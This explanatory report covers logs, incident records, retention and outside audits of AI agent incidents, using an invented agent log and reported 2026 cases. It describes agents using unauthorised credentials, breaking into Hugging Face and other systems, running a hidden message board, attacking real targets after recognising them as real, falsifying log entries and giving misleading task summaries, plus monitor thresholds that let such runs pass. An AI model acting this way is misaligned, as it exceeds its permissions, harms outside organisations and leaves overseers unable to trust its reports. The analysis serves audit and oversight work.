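# Audit trails and triaged incident records in frontier AI development: completeness, retention and access

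## What logs and incident records are, and what an auditor needs from them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their systems keep logs as the models run, recording inputs, outputs, the tools a model used and who started the job. Their staff also write incident records, which are accounts of events that went wrong. Outsiders who want to check a company's conduct, such as regulators, hired auditors or research organisations, have to work from logs, incident records or both, and the two support quite different conclusions.

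The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when several AI agents did things nobody had authorised. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that the debate since then has been partly about whether anyone has identified the full scope of such incidents.

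### One event, recorded twice

A sequential log is a record that software writes in order as events happen, before anyone judges which of them matter. A triaged incident record is an account that someone writes after deciding that an event counts as an incident. It usually includes a summary, a severity rating and a cause.

An invented example shows how much a log and an incident record can differ. In the early hours of 3 May, an agent at a developer starts repairing a data job that keeps failing. The log below is much shortened, and its fields loosely follow the format that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes for every logged event: a number, a time, an actor, an event type and details.

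```
4471  02:13:58  run-88     TaskStart   "repair nightly data job", requested by eng-204
4472  02:14:09  run-88     ToolCall    open shared/config.yaml
4473  02:14:09  run-88     ToolResult  ok, 212 lines
4474  02:14:31  run-88     Reasoning   "Key K-19 is the payments team's. It should have read access."
4475  02:14:40  run-88     ToolCall    query payments database with key K-19
4476  02:14:41  run-88     ToolResult  ok, 3,112 rows
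4477  02:15:20  monitor-2  Check       run-88 score 0.31, threshold 0.50, no alert
4478  02:16:02  run-88     TaskEnd     "Job repaired. All checks pass."
```

Eleven days later someone on the payments team notices an unfamiliar query and raises it. The safety staff investigate and file this:

> Incident 31 occurred on 3 May, and a member of the payments team discovered it on 14 May. Its severity was 2 of 4. An internal coding agent used another team's access key to read customer payment records while repairing a data job. No records left company systems. The agent could use the key because an engineer had stored it in plain text in a shared file. The team revoked the key. Staff searched the previous 30 days of logs and found four similar runs.

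Line 4475 of the log is a successful query, like thousands of others that night, and nothing marks it as wrong. The incident report's writer judged that the agent had no permission, and added the discovery date, the severity, the cause, the four similar runs and the finding that no records had left the company. Most of this information came from outside this run, from the key's owner, network records and other transcripts.

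The writer also left out that a monitor had scored the run at 0.31, below the alert threshold of 0.50, so no alert was raised. The report doesn't mention that the agent had noted whose key it was before using it, or that the agent's closing summary omitted the key. From the report alone, a reader will conclude that a key was stored carelessly and that the problem is now fixed. With the log, they will also want to know who chose the threshold and whether staff can rely on what agents tell them at the end of a task. The omissions need not be dishonest, since the writer had only a paragraph and had to choose what to include.

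Real reports have much the same structure. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists six that OpenAI published in September 2026. One concerns an unreleased research model that inserted unrelated instructions into its task summaries. That report includes a discovery date (9 August), a short description and a count of 27 affected summaries.

Whether the invented event is an "incident" depends on the definition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition, which requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. If reading those 3,112 rows breached the customers' privacy rights, the developer had an incident on 3 May. Otherwise it had a hazard, which a count of incidents in the OECD's sense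 would omit. Developers choose their own definitions, so two companies with identical logs could publish very different numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public description of how it meets the laws on frontier AI, mentions an internal response plan whose scope is broad and whose definitions are "optimized for operational decision-making".

### The logs a developer can hold

Most of the information that matters for agents is in transcripts, which are logs of single AI runs. A transcript contains the run's inputs and outputs, the tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning if the developer keeps it. Ezell and colleagues want the log to also cover every component around the model, such as the filters that screen its inputs and the code that passes its commands to tools, because a fault in any of these can cause an incident. The monitor's score in line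 4477 is one such entry.

Transcripts can come from training, evaluations or internal use. Training runs produce technical logs (settings, code and data versions, test results, saved copies of the model). Where a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, the runs also produce transcripts of those attempts, and some of these show misbehaviour. According to Financial Express, several instances of a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series inserted instructions into their summaries during training to hide mistakes from the user. Evaluations, in which staff or outside testers set a model tasks to measure what it can do, also produce transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* encourages evaluators to share what they find in them, in the hope of a more quantitative picture of how agents behave. Internal use, which also produces transcripts, is the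 everyday work that a company's own staff hand to agents, like the data job above.

User conversations are the most private of these records and, for some purposes, the most informative. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models at OpenAI to detect and diagnose failures from the way users respond. She argues that some failures arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, so nobody could have written a test for them. These records are incomplete because, as Ezell and colleagues note, OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the company by default stores nothing.

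Two further logs concern people more than models. Staff-access logs record who accessed what. OpenAI's framework lists "detailed logging" among the controls on unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but says only that monitoring and logging "may" happen when access is granted through an interface. The second kind of log records safety decisions. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. Ojewale and colleagues propose that developers log such decisions as separate events, each with a named owner, a reason and a scope. These events include approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations that someone did a required check. They write that organisations currently tend to leave this information scattered across configuration files, tickets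 and email threads.

An audit trail is a set of logs and decision records organised so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened, when, and on whose authority. Shared identifiers provide most of the links between records. If the records of a model's approval and deployment carry the same model number, an auditor can match them and check which came first. For the invented event, a proper trail would lead from line 4477 to the person who set the threshold at 0.50 and to the reasons they gave.

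### Four audit tasks

An auditor may want to reconstruct one event, estimate how often such events occur, test a developer's claim that none occurred, or find patterns across organisations.

Investigators need the log to reconstruct an incident. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's safeguards had failed to catch the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults have different remedies, and to tell them apart an investigator needs the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the written reasoning. A triaged record still helps because it shows the investigator which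 few minutes to examine among months of logs.

Even a perfect log shows the order of events but not their cause, as Ojewale and colleagues concede. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, listed the access an outside investigation of agent misbehaviour might require, which goes well beyond logs. According to The Decoder's summary, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases.

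To estimate how often something happens, an auditor needs a denominator, which incident reports seldom include. The 27 altered summaries would be 27% of the total if the model wrote 100 summaries, but about 3 in a million if it wrote ten million. According to The Standard, OpenAI warned that its six reports were not evidence of how often its models misbehave. A rate has to come from a defined population of transcripts. Anthropic gives such a rate for its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape a sandbox, the closed environment that testers put it in, in 1.5% of test runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports the company's explanation that these were adversarial tests, with tasks the model could complete only by escaping. An auditor can therefore use the rate for those tests but can infer very little from it about ordinary use.

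A claim that nothing happened is the hardest to check, because an incident file can be empty either when there were no incidents or when nobody looked for them. Sampling the log gives only limited assurance. If an auditor draws 3,000 transcripts at random, reads them perfectly and finds no incident, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That rate would still allow about 1,000 incidents in a million transcripts. If the million contained 100 incidents, a sample of 3,000 would miss all of them about three times in four. Refuting the claim is much easier, because it takes only one good record, which can come from outside the developer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's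 edit history. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode.

Triaged records are useful for finding patterns across organisations. No company will pool its raw transcripts, and few readers could cope with them if it did, but short reports in a common format can be collected in an incident database. Readers can then sort them by type of harm, kind of system or apparent cause. Their findings will depend on who chose the entries. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, includes 18 cases from METR's own evaluations, which staff picked as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. Such a collection is good evidence that a kind of behaviour exists, but poor evidence of how common it is or which company's models are worse.

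### From events to records

Between an event and an entry in a database lie four steps, and some events drop out at each. As a product:

**records = events × share logged × share noticed × share reported × share accepted**

Each share is a fraction of the events that passed the previous step. The developer's software has to log the event, and a person or monitor has to notice it in the log. The developer then has to report it outside the company, and whoever maintains the database has to accept the report as meeting the criteria for an entry. The formula is a simplification, because a customer's complaint or a journalist's call sometimes alerts people to an event that no software logged.

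The table below gives a first year with invented numbers, and then three different second years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, more events | Year 2, better noticing | Year 2, fewer events, much better noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share logged | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share noticed | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share reported | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share accepted | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
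| **Records** | **100** | **200** | **200** | **200** |

The number of incidents a developer reports publicly can double from one year to the next for different reasons. Its models may have caused twice as many incidents, or its monitoring may have improved while the number of incidents stayed the same. The number of incidents may even have halved, if monitoring improved enough to catch a much larger share of them. The public count alone doesn't show which of these happened. A developer that improves its monitoring will look worse as a result, which gives developers a reason not to improve it.

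An auditor with access to the logs can measure some of the shares. The auditor might plant 200 staged events to estimate the share noticed. If the monitors and reviewers catch ten, the measured share is 5%. Staged events may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and a small error in the share can greatly change the estimated number of events. In the first year, 100 records and the shares in the table imply 10,000 events. If the true share noticed were 2% instead of 5%, the same 100 records would imply 25,000.

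The later steps involve judgement and sometimes the company's own interests. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki episode and chose not to disclose it. According to The Standard, the company said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In the formula, this is an event that the company noticed but did not report. Companies may notice far more incidents than they publish. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) compares the six cases that OpenAI disclosed with an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These figures do not give a reporting rate, because the larger one covers two companies and includes tests in which staff were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave.

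### Why someone has to triage

Developers have too many logs to read in full, and privacy prevents them from publishing everything for others to read. Asianet Newsable reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Developers therefore screen their logs automatically, and people review what the screen flags. Someone then triages the flagged events, deciding which count as incidents, how serious they are and who must be told. In OpenAI's framework, alerts may also come from employees, users, regulators or the press, and a separate analysis determines whether the law requires an outside report.

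Rare events make screening costly even when the screen is good. Suppose that 1,000,000 transcripts contain 100 incidents, and that a monitor has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the real incidents, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it also flags 1% of the harmless transcripts:

- true alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of alerts that are real: 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%

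A reviewer would open around 112 flagged transcripts for each real incident found. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take roughly 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person, and the monitor would still have missed ten incidents. Running a second monitor of the same quality over the alerts would cut the false ones to about 100 and the true ones to 81, on the generous assumption that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. The threshold in the invented log reflects this trade-off. At 0.30, the monitor would have flagged the agent's run on the night it happened, along with every harmless run that scored between 0.30 and 0.50.

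Triage therefore produces its own evidence, which an auditor should want to see. If a reviewer closes an alert in twenty seconds, the alert does not appear in the incident file, and the raw transcript does not show that it was dismissed. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the audit trail record when someone detected an issue, who triaged it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. With that log, an auditor can re-read a sample of the dismissed alerts and estimate how often the reviewers were wrong. The ten incidents that the monitor never flagged are harder to find, because they are among some 990,000 unflagged transcripts and an auditor reading at random would almost certainly miss them. Planting events to see whether the monitor flags them is a more promising test.

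### Completeness, integrity, retention and access

Completeness is the share of relevant events that a record contains, within a stated scope and period. Integrity means that the entries were true when written and have not changed since. A record can have either without the other. If the agent had queried the payments database through a tool that wasn't connected to the log, lines 4475 and 4476 would not exist, but every remaining line would be authentic. If an engineer had later changed the score in line 4477 from 0.31 to 0.13, the log would still cover the whole run, but that entry would be false.

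Technical safeguards mostly protect against the second fault. In a hash chain, for instance, each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so later edits show. Ojewale and colleagues note that a successful check of the chain establishes only that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log". The check cannot detect an event that was never logged, and it cannot show that an entry is true. The log may preserve exactly what an agent wrote, such as "All checks pass", even if the statement is misleading. Ezell and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

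Retention and access are also separate. A retention period is how long the developer keeps a record before deleting or overwriting it. A preservation hold is an order or decision that suspends deletion of particular records during a dispute or investigation. An access right specifies what kind of reader may see a record and under what conditions. A developer might keep every transcript for ten years but show none to outsiders, or give a regulator full access to logs that it deletes each week.

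An auditor can be given part of a log without being given all of it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted extracts from the logs. Developers would keep the complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation needs more time, and give investigators the complete logs on request. Ojewale and colleagues propose putting fingerprints and redacted summaries in the trail itself, with pointers to fuller logs kept under stricter controls. They would also log each inspection so that later readers can see who examined what.

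How long logs should be kept depends on the discovery lag, the time from an event to when the responsible organisation recognises it. In the invented case the lag was 11 days. If the developer keeps raw logs for 30 days, its investigators had 19 days left to place a hold on them. If the payments team had noticed the query on day 45, the logs would already have been deleted. Staff could still have written a report, but it would have lacked the agent's remark about the key and the monitor's score, and no auditor could have checked it.

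## How long developers took to notice their agents' incidents in 2026

In the main cases of 2026, developers took anywhere from less than a day to three months or more to notice their agents' incidents. The developers had usually logged what their agents did, but often nobody had read the logs. Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs, but either the people who could have stopped the agents never heard about the signs or the staff on duty decided not to act.

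OpenAI's incident has the fullest public history. The company's technical report of 26 August lists dated events from April to July. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which models try to find and exploit software flaws, when they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Public information about what staff knew before July comes largely from OpenAI itself. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that worked with METR, lists OpenAI's own investigation process as out of scope.

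### What OpenAI's staff saw before the intrusion

The agents worked in sandboxes, many of them without internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. On 20 April an agent wrote a file to that server, the earliest such write OpenAI has confirmed. On 12 May another agent, in a training run, lacked a file it needed and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the server became a message board that OpenAI hadn't planned. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. OpenAI could later date these steps, several to the minute, so its systems must have held evidence of them.

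An internal team noticed fairly quickly, observing an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access around 26 May. But according to OpenAI's summary of the report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July. The first security incident on the company's timeline dates from 5 July, almost six weeks after the team's observation.

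Also on 26 May, agents used access tokens that some Hugging Face users had exposed online to create a repository and a small application on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack. It was still an unauthorised use of another company's service, and OpenAI did not describe it publicly until three months later.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package server, and the next day a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test could continue. Software had logged the activity, a monitor had flagged it and responders had explained it correctly, so the failure was in triage. An auditor would want to know whether the on-call staff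 had heard about the sighting in May.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account, along with other signs of a complete takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which incidentally cleared the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again and set up a new board by a different method.

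This was the only time before the intrusion that OpenAI opened a formal incident. Staff treated the event as a compromised server, which probably affected what they looked for. The obvious remedy for a compromised server is to fix the vulnerability and rebuild. That description did not cover agents passing each other notes, which the on-call responders had found eight days earlier. OpenAI now concedes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories, and it is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate.

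OpenAI did not monitor the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour throughout these evaluations, although it already had software that did this for many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the system it now runs would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

That estimate may be generous. After the attack, OpenAI tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so a test on the same events is easier to pass than a test on new ones. Paging someone also only helps if that person stops the run. Responders received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

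### The intrusion in two sets of logs

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and were active there until 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Hugging Face therefore took between two and five days to notice, and probably nearer two, since the intrusion ended on the Monday. According to the disclosure, a language model sifted the company's security logs, and a combination of signals from them exposed the intrusion. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

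Hugging Face's staff knew on 16 July that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model it was or who ran it. Their fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July in some 6,280 clusters. Much of the material came from an outside machine the agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, and matched them to logs from its own platform. The count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher. It deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material.

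A complete version of that log could have shown how the agents moved through Hugging Face, but it would have started too late to include the notes from May, the alert of 27 June or the agents' reason for wanting the data. OpenAI held those records but did not yet know there was anything in them to look for. On 17 July, after reading the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

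On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials inside the research network. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that employees began to see signs of the incident over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which is consistent with the alert.

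On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These shared identifiers linked the two companies' logs.

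OpenAI took nine days from the first entry on 11 July to notice the incident, and did so partly by luck. The alert of 19 July went off because agents had targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company describes as separate from the chain of events leading to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have gone off. OpenAI might then have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the server's name, or much later.

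The published accounts have also changed since. Forlini reports that Hugging Face quietly edited its reconstruction to make clear that the cloud company Modal had not itself been breached, although the agents had used one of its customers' applications as a base. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure as long as each correction is dated, because readers can then see what the organisations knew and when. If an organisation overwrites a triaged record instead, auditors can't use that record to see what it originally got wrong.

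### Anthropic's search of stored transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July staff stopped all cybersecurity tests and began searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. On 24 July they identified three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published the report on 30 July.

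In each case a model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. In one incident, a model attacked a real company in four runs because the company's web address matched the fictional target's name, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

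In all four runs of the first incident, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning, in plain English, that the system was real, and it kept going. Anyone who had read one of those transcripts in April or May would probably have raised an alarm. But no incident record existed, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was open to the internet. The victims did not supply a record either, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own search.

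Anthropic did have some monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. Sampling copes badly with events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Suppose reviewers had checked a random tenth of the runs and recognised every problem they saw:

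- chance of finding at least one of the six runs: 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%
- chance of finding all three incidents: (1 − 0.9⁴) × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.3%

The second figure is so low because two of the incidents left only one transcript each. A full search found them all in about a day. Nearly all of the lag therefore came before anyone decided to look, and better search tools alone would have shortened it very little.

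Both developers have since extended their monitoring. Anthropic now runs a classifier during its internal cybersecurity tests that blocks attempts to escape the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If the alert is severe and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These changes should shorten the lag for behaviour that the monitors recognise, but people still have to judge the alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

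### The lags compared

Two more cases have only rough dates. An incident in a test of Google's Gemini model took place in May and was confirmed in September. Google may have known earlier, so the gap between those months is an upper limit on the discovery lag. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI learned of it in August. It had been investigating its agents' conduct since at least 20 July, which suggests that a close investigation of one incident may not reveal others.

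Each lag in the table is the time between the event and the developer's discovery of it. Where only the month is known, the lag is a range covering every possible day.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notification | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' message board | 12 May | About 26 May (one team); responders shut it down on 20 July | Internal matter | About 14 days to the first sighting, 69 to the shutdown |
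| OpenAI: use of exposed Hugging Face tokens | 26 May | Unknown, by 26 August | Unknown | At most 92 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Unknown | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI: takeover of package server | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July, to the software's maker | 9 days |
| OpenAI: intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI: takeover of research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | Internal matter | Less than a day |
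| Anthropic: three incidents | April for the earliest, unknown for the rest | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Google: Gemini test | May | Unknown, by September | Unknown | At most 152 days |

The figure in the first row depends on what counts as the company noticing. One team had seen the board after two weeks, the on-call responders knew of it after 46 days, and OpenAI shut it down after 69 days. A developer that wanted a flattering figure could report only the first. An auditor should ask for all three, because the gaps between them show how long escalation took.

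Once the developers understood what had happened, they told the victims quickly. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic took three days, including a weekend. The long delays came before the developers understood, so legal reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened them.

### Would the logs still have existed?

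Anthropic could find an incident from April because it still had the transcripts in late July. A simple test of how much this retention matters assumes that software deletes every log entry a fixed number of days after writing it, and that staff place a preservation hold only on the day they discover the incident. For the message board, the test uses 20 July as the day of discovery.

| Incident | 7 days | 30 days | 180 days |
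|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Package server | Takeover lost, later activity kept | Kept | Kept |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Only the last day kept | Kept | Kept |
| Message board | Origin lost | Origin lost | Kept |
| Medicare portal | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Exposed tokens, Gemini test | Unknown | Unknown | Kept |

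With a seven-day retention period, OpenAI's investigators would have had entries only from 13 July onwards. They could have seen the end of the attack on Hugging Face but not how the agents got in. With 30 days, they would have had the whole attack but not its origins in May, which included the first notes between agents and the first unauthorised internet access.

An early hold would have saved only part of the record. If the on-call staff had frozen the logs on 27 June under a 30-day policy, the surviving entries would have begun on 28 May, two days after agents first reached the internet. A hold at the time of the first sighting, around 26 May, would have saved the note of 12 May but not the file of 20 April. Responders preserved the server's storage on 5 July before they understood what the agents had been doing with it, which is a good argument for preserving first and triaging afterwards.

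A hold on log deletion also has to outlast the investigation. OpenAI published its report 37 days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Without a hold, a 30-day retention policy would have erased the logs of 11 July by 10 August, during the investigation. Outsiders may request records even later. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

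These retention periods are hypothetical. The searches show only that Anthropic kept some test transcripts for at least 85 days, and that OpenAI still had evidence of a note that was 69 days old when it shut the board down. Neither figure is a retention policy. We can't infer the policy from the companies' terms for storing customers' conversations either, because these records came from the developers' own training and tests.

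### Incidents that nobody has noticed

The table can include only incidents that someone eventually found. Any that remain unnoticed have lags that are still growing, so the table understates the true lags, and its 180-day column is less reassuring than it looks. The searches were also limited in scope; Anthropic's first covered only cybersecurity tests with possible internet access, so it could not have found misconduct in other kinds of work.

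An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten incidents happen on 1 June, and the developer notices seven of them after 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 days and never notices the other three. By 1 October, 122 days later, it has noticed five, with a median lag of 20 days. The median for all ten is 120 days, halfway between 80 and 160.

Deleting logs early makes the figures look even better. If the same developer erased its logs after 30 days and had no other way of finding incidents, it would find only the first three, and its median lag would halve to 10 days.

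## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack: working from raw transcripts

OpenAI held most of the logs behind its account of the Hugging Face attack, so nobody outside the company could check that account without its help. In late July, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research read some of the logs on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days over three visits. The researchers worked first from a small selection of transcripts and then from a nearly complete set, and they estimated how much was missing from each.

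OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the ExploitGym test, according to The Decoder. The transcripts suggest a different motive. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

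The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. AI analysts reviewed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When they had to choose one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

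The attack was also much larger than the investigators could have seen from a few dozen transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

### The selected transcripts and the fuller set

When the investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the board. They asked for broader data, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts. Late on the last day, it gave them the full set of 1.2 million board entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and together they made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

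OpenAI had chosen these transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This kind of triage finds good examples quickly, but even if every transcript had belonged to an attacker, the set would have covered only about 41% of the 700.

After the first visit, the investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the further data they would need and offered to continue with the existing data if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, explaining that it would need substantial extra time to collect everything.

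On the second visit, the outside investigators therefore had the same transcripts. They asked how OpenAI had assembled them. They also decoded files from the board and tested how much of the attack the transcripts covered, and found that most of it was missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, got a similar result, and invited the investigators back to work with a fuller set.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran one simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by the two letters with which agents began their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier selection, the total was about 1,300, so roughly 180 transcripts must have been in both sets. An auditor can assess a search like this because its criteria are exact and anyone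 with access can run it again.

The table compares the three visits. Models read text in word fragments called tokens, and the last row gives the most tokens that the investigators' AI analysts could process.

| | First visit, 29–31 July | Second visit, 5–6 August | Third visit, 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 285 | The same 285 | About 1,300 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Signs of intrusion | Signs of intrusion | One search for the board's address, plus the earlier set |
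| Board entries | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |

Before the third visit, the investigators had some basic facts wrong. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in the board's messages and the agents' reasoning, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It was an agent's name, and it usually referred to a leading coordinator that sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. After the second visit, the investigators were also still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the fuller set, they could see who had written and read the messages, and could work out how the joint projects had developed.

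The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small tests. The extra data may have contributed little to this discovery. If the first 285 transcripts had the same rate, about 20 of them already contained falsified entries, and the investigators' earlier search for deception had missed them. By August they also knew the agents' jargon better and had ten times the processing speed they had started with, so comparing the three visits does not isolate the value of more data.

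A fuller set of transcripts is most clearly useful for studying rare behaviour. The investigators searched all 1,300 transcripts for agents that had thought of telling a human about the misconduct, and found between three and six, none of which did so. If the true number was five, a random selection of 285 transcripts would have had about a 29% chance of including none of them, and an investigator might then have reported that no agent had considered telling a human. OpenAI had selected transcripts for signs of intrusion rather than at random, so any rate calculated from them would have described agents that looked like attackers, and might not have held for agents on the board in general.

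### Tracing messages back to their authors

To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators needed a second record of the same events that did not depend on the first. They used the message board. Its contents came from the storage of OpenAI's package server, whereas the transcripts came from the system that logged the agents' runs. The final version of the test had four steps:

1. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from those written on the board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
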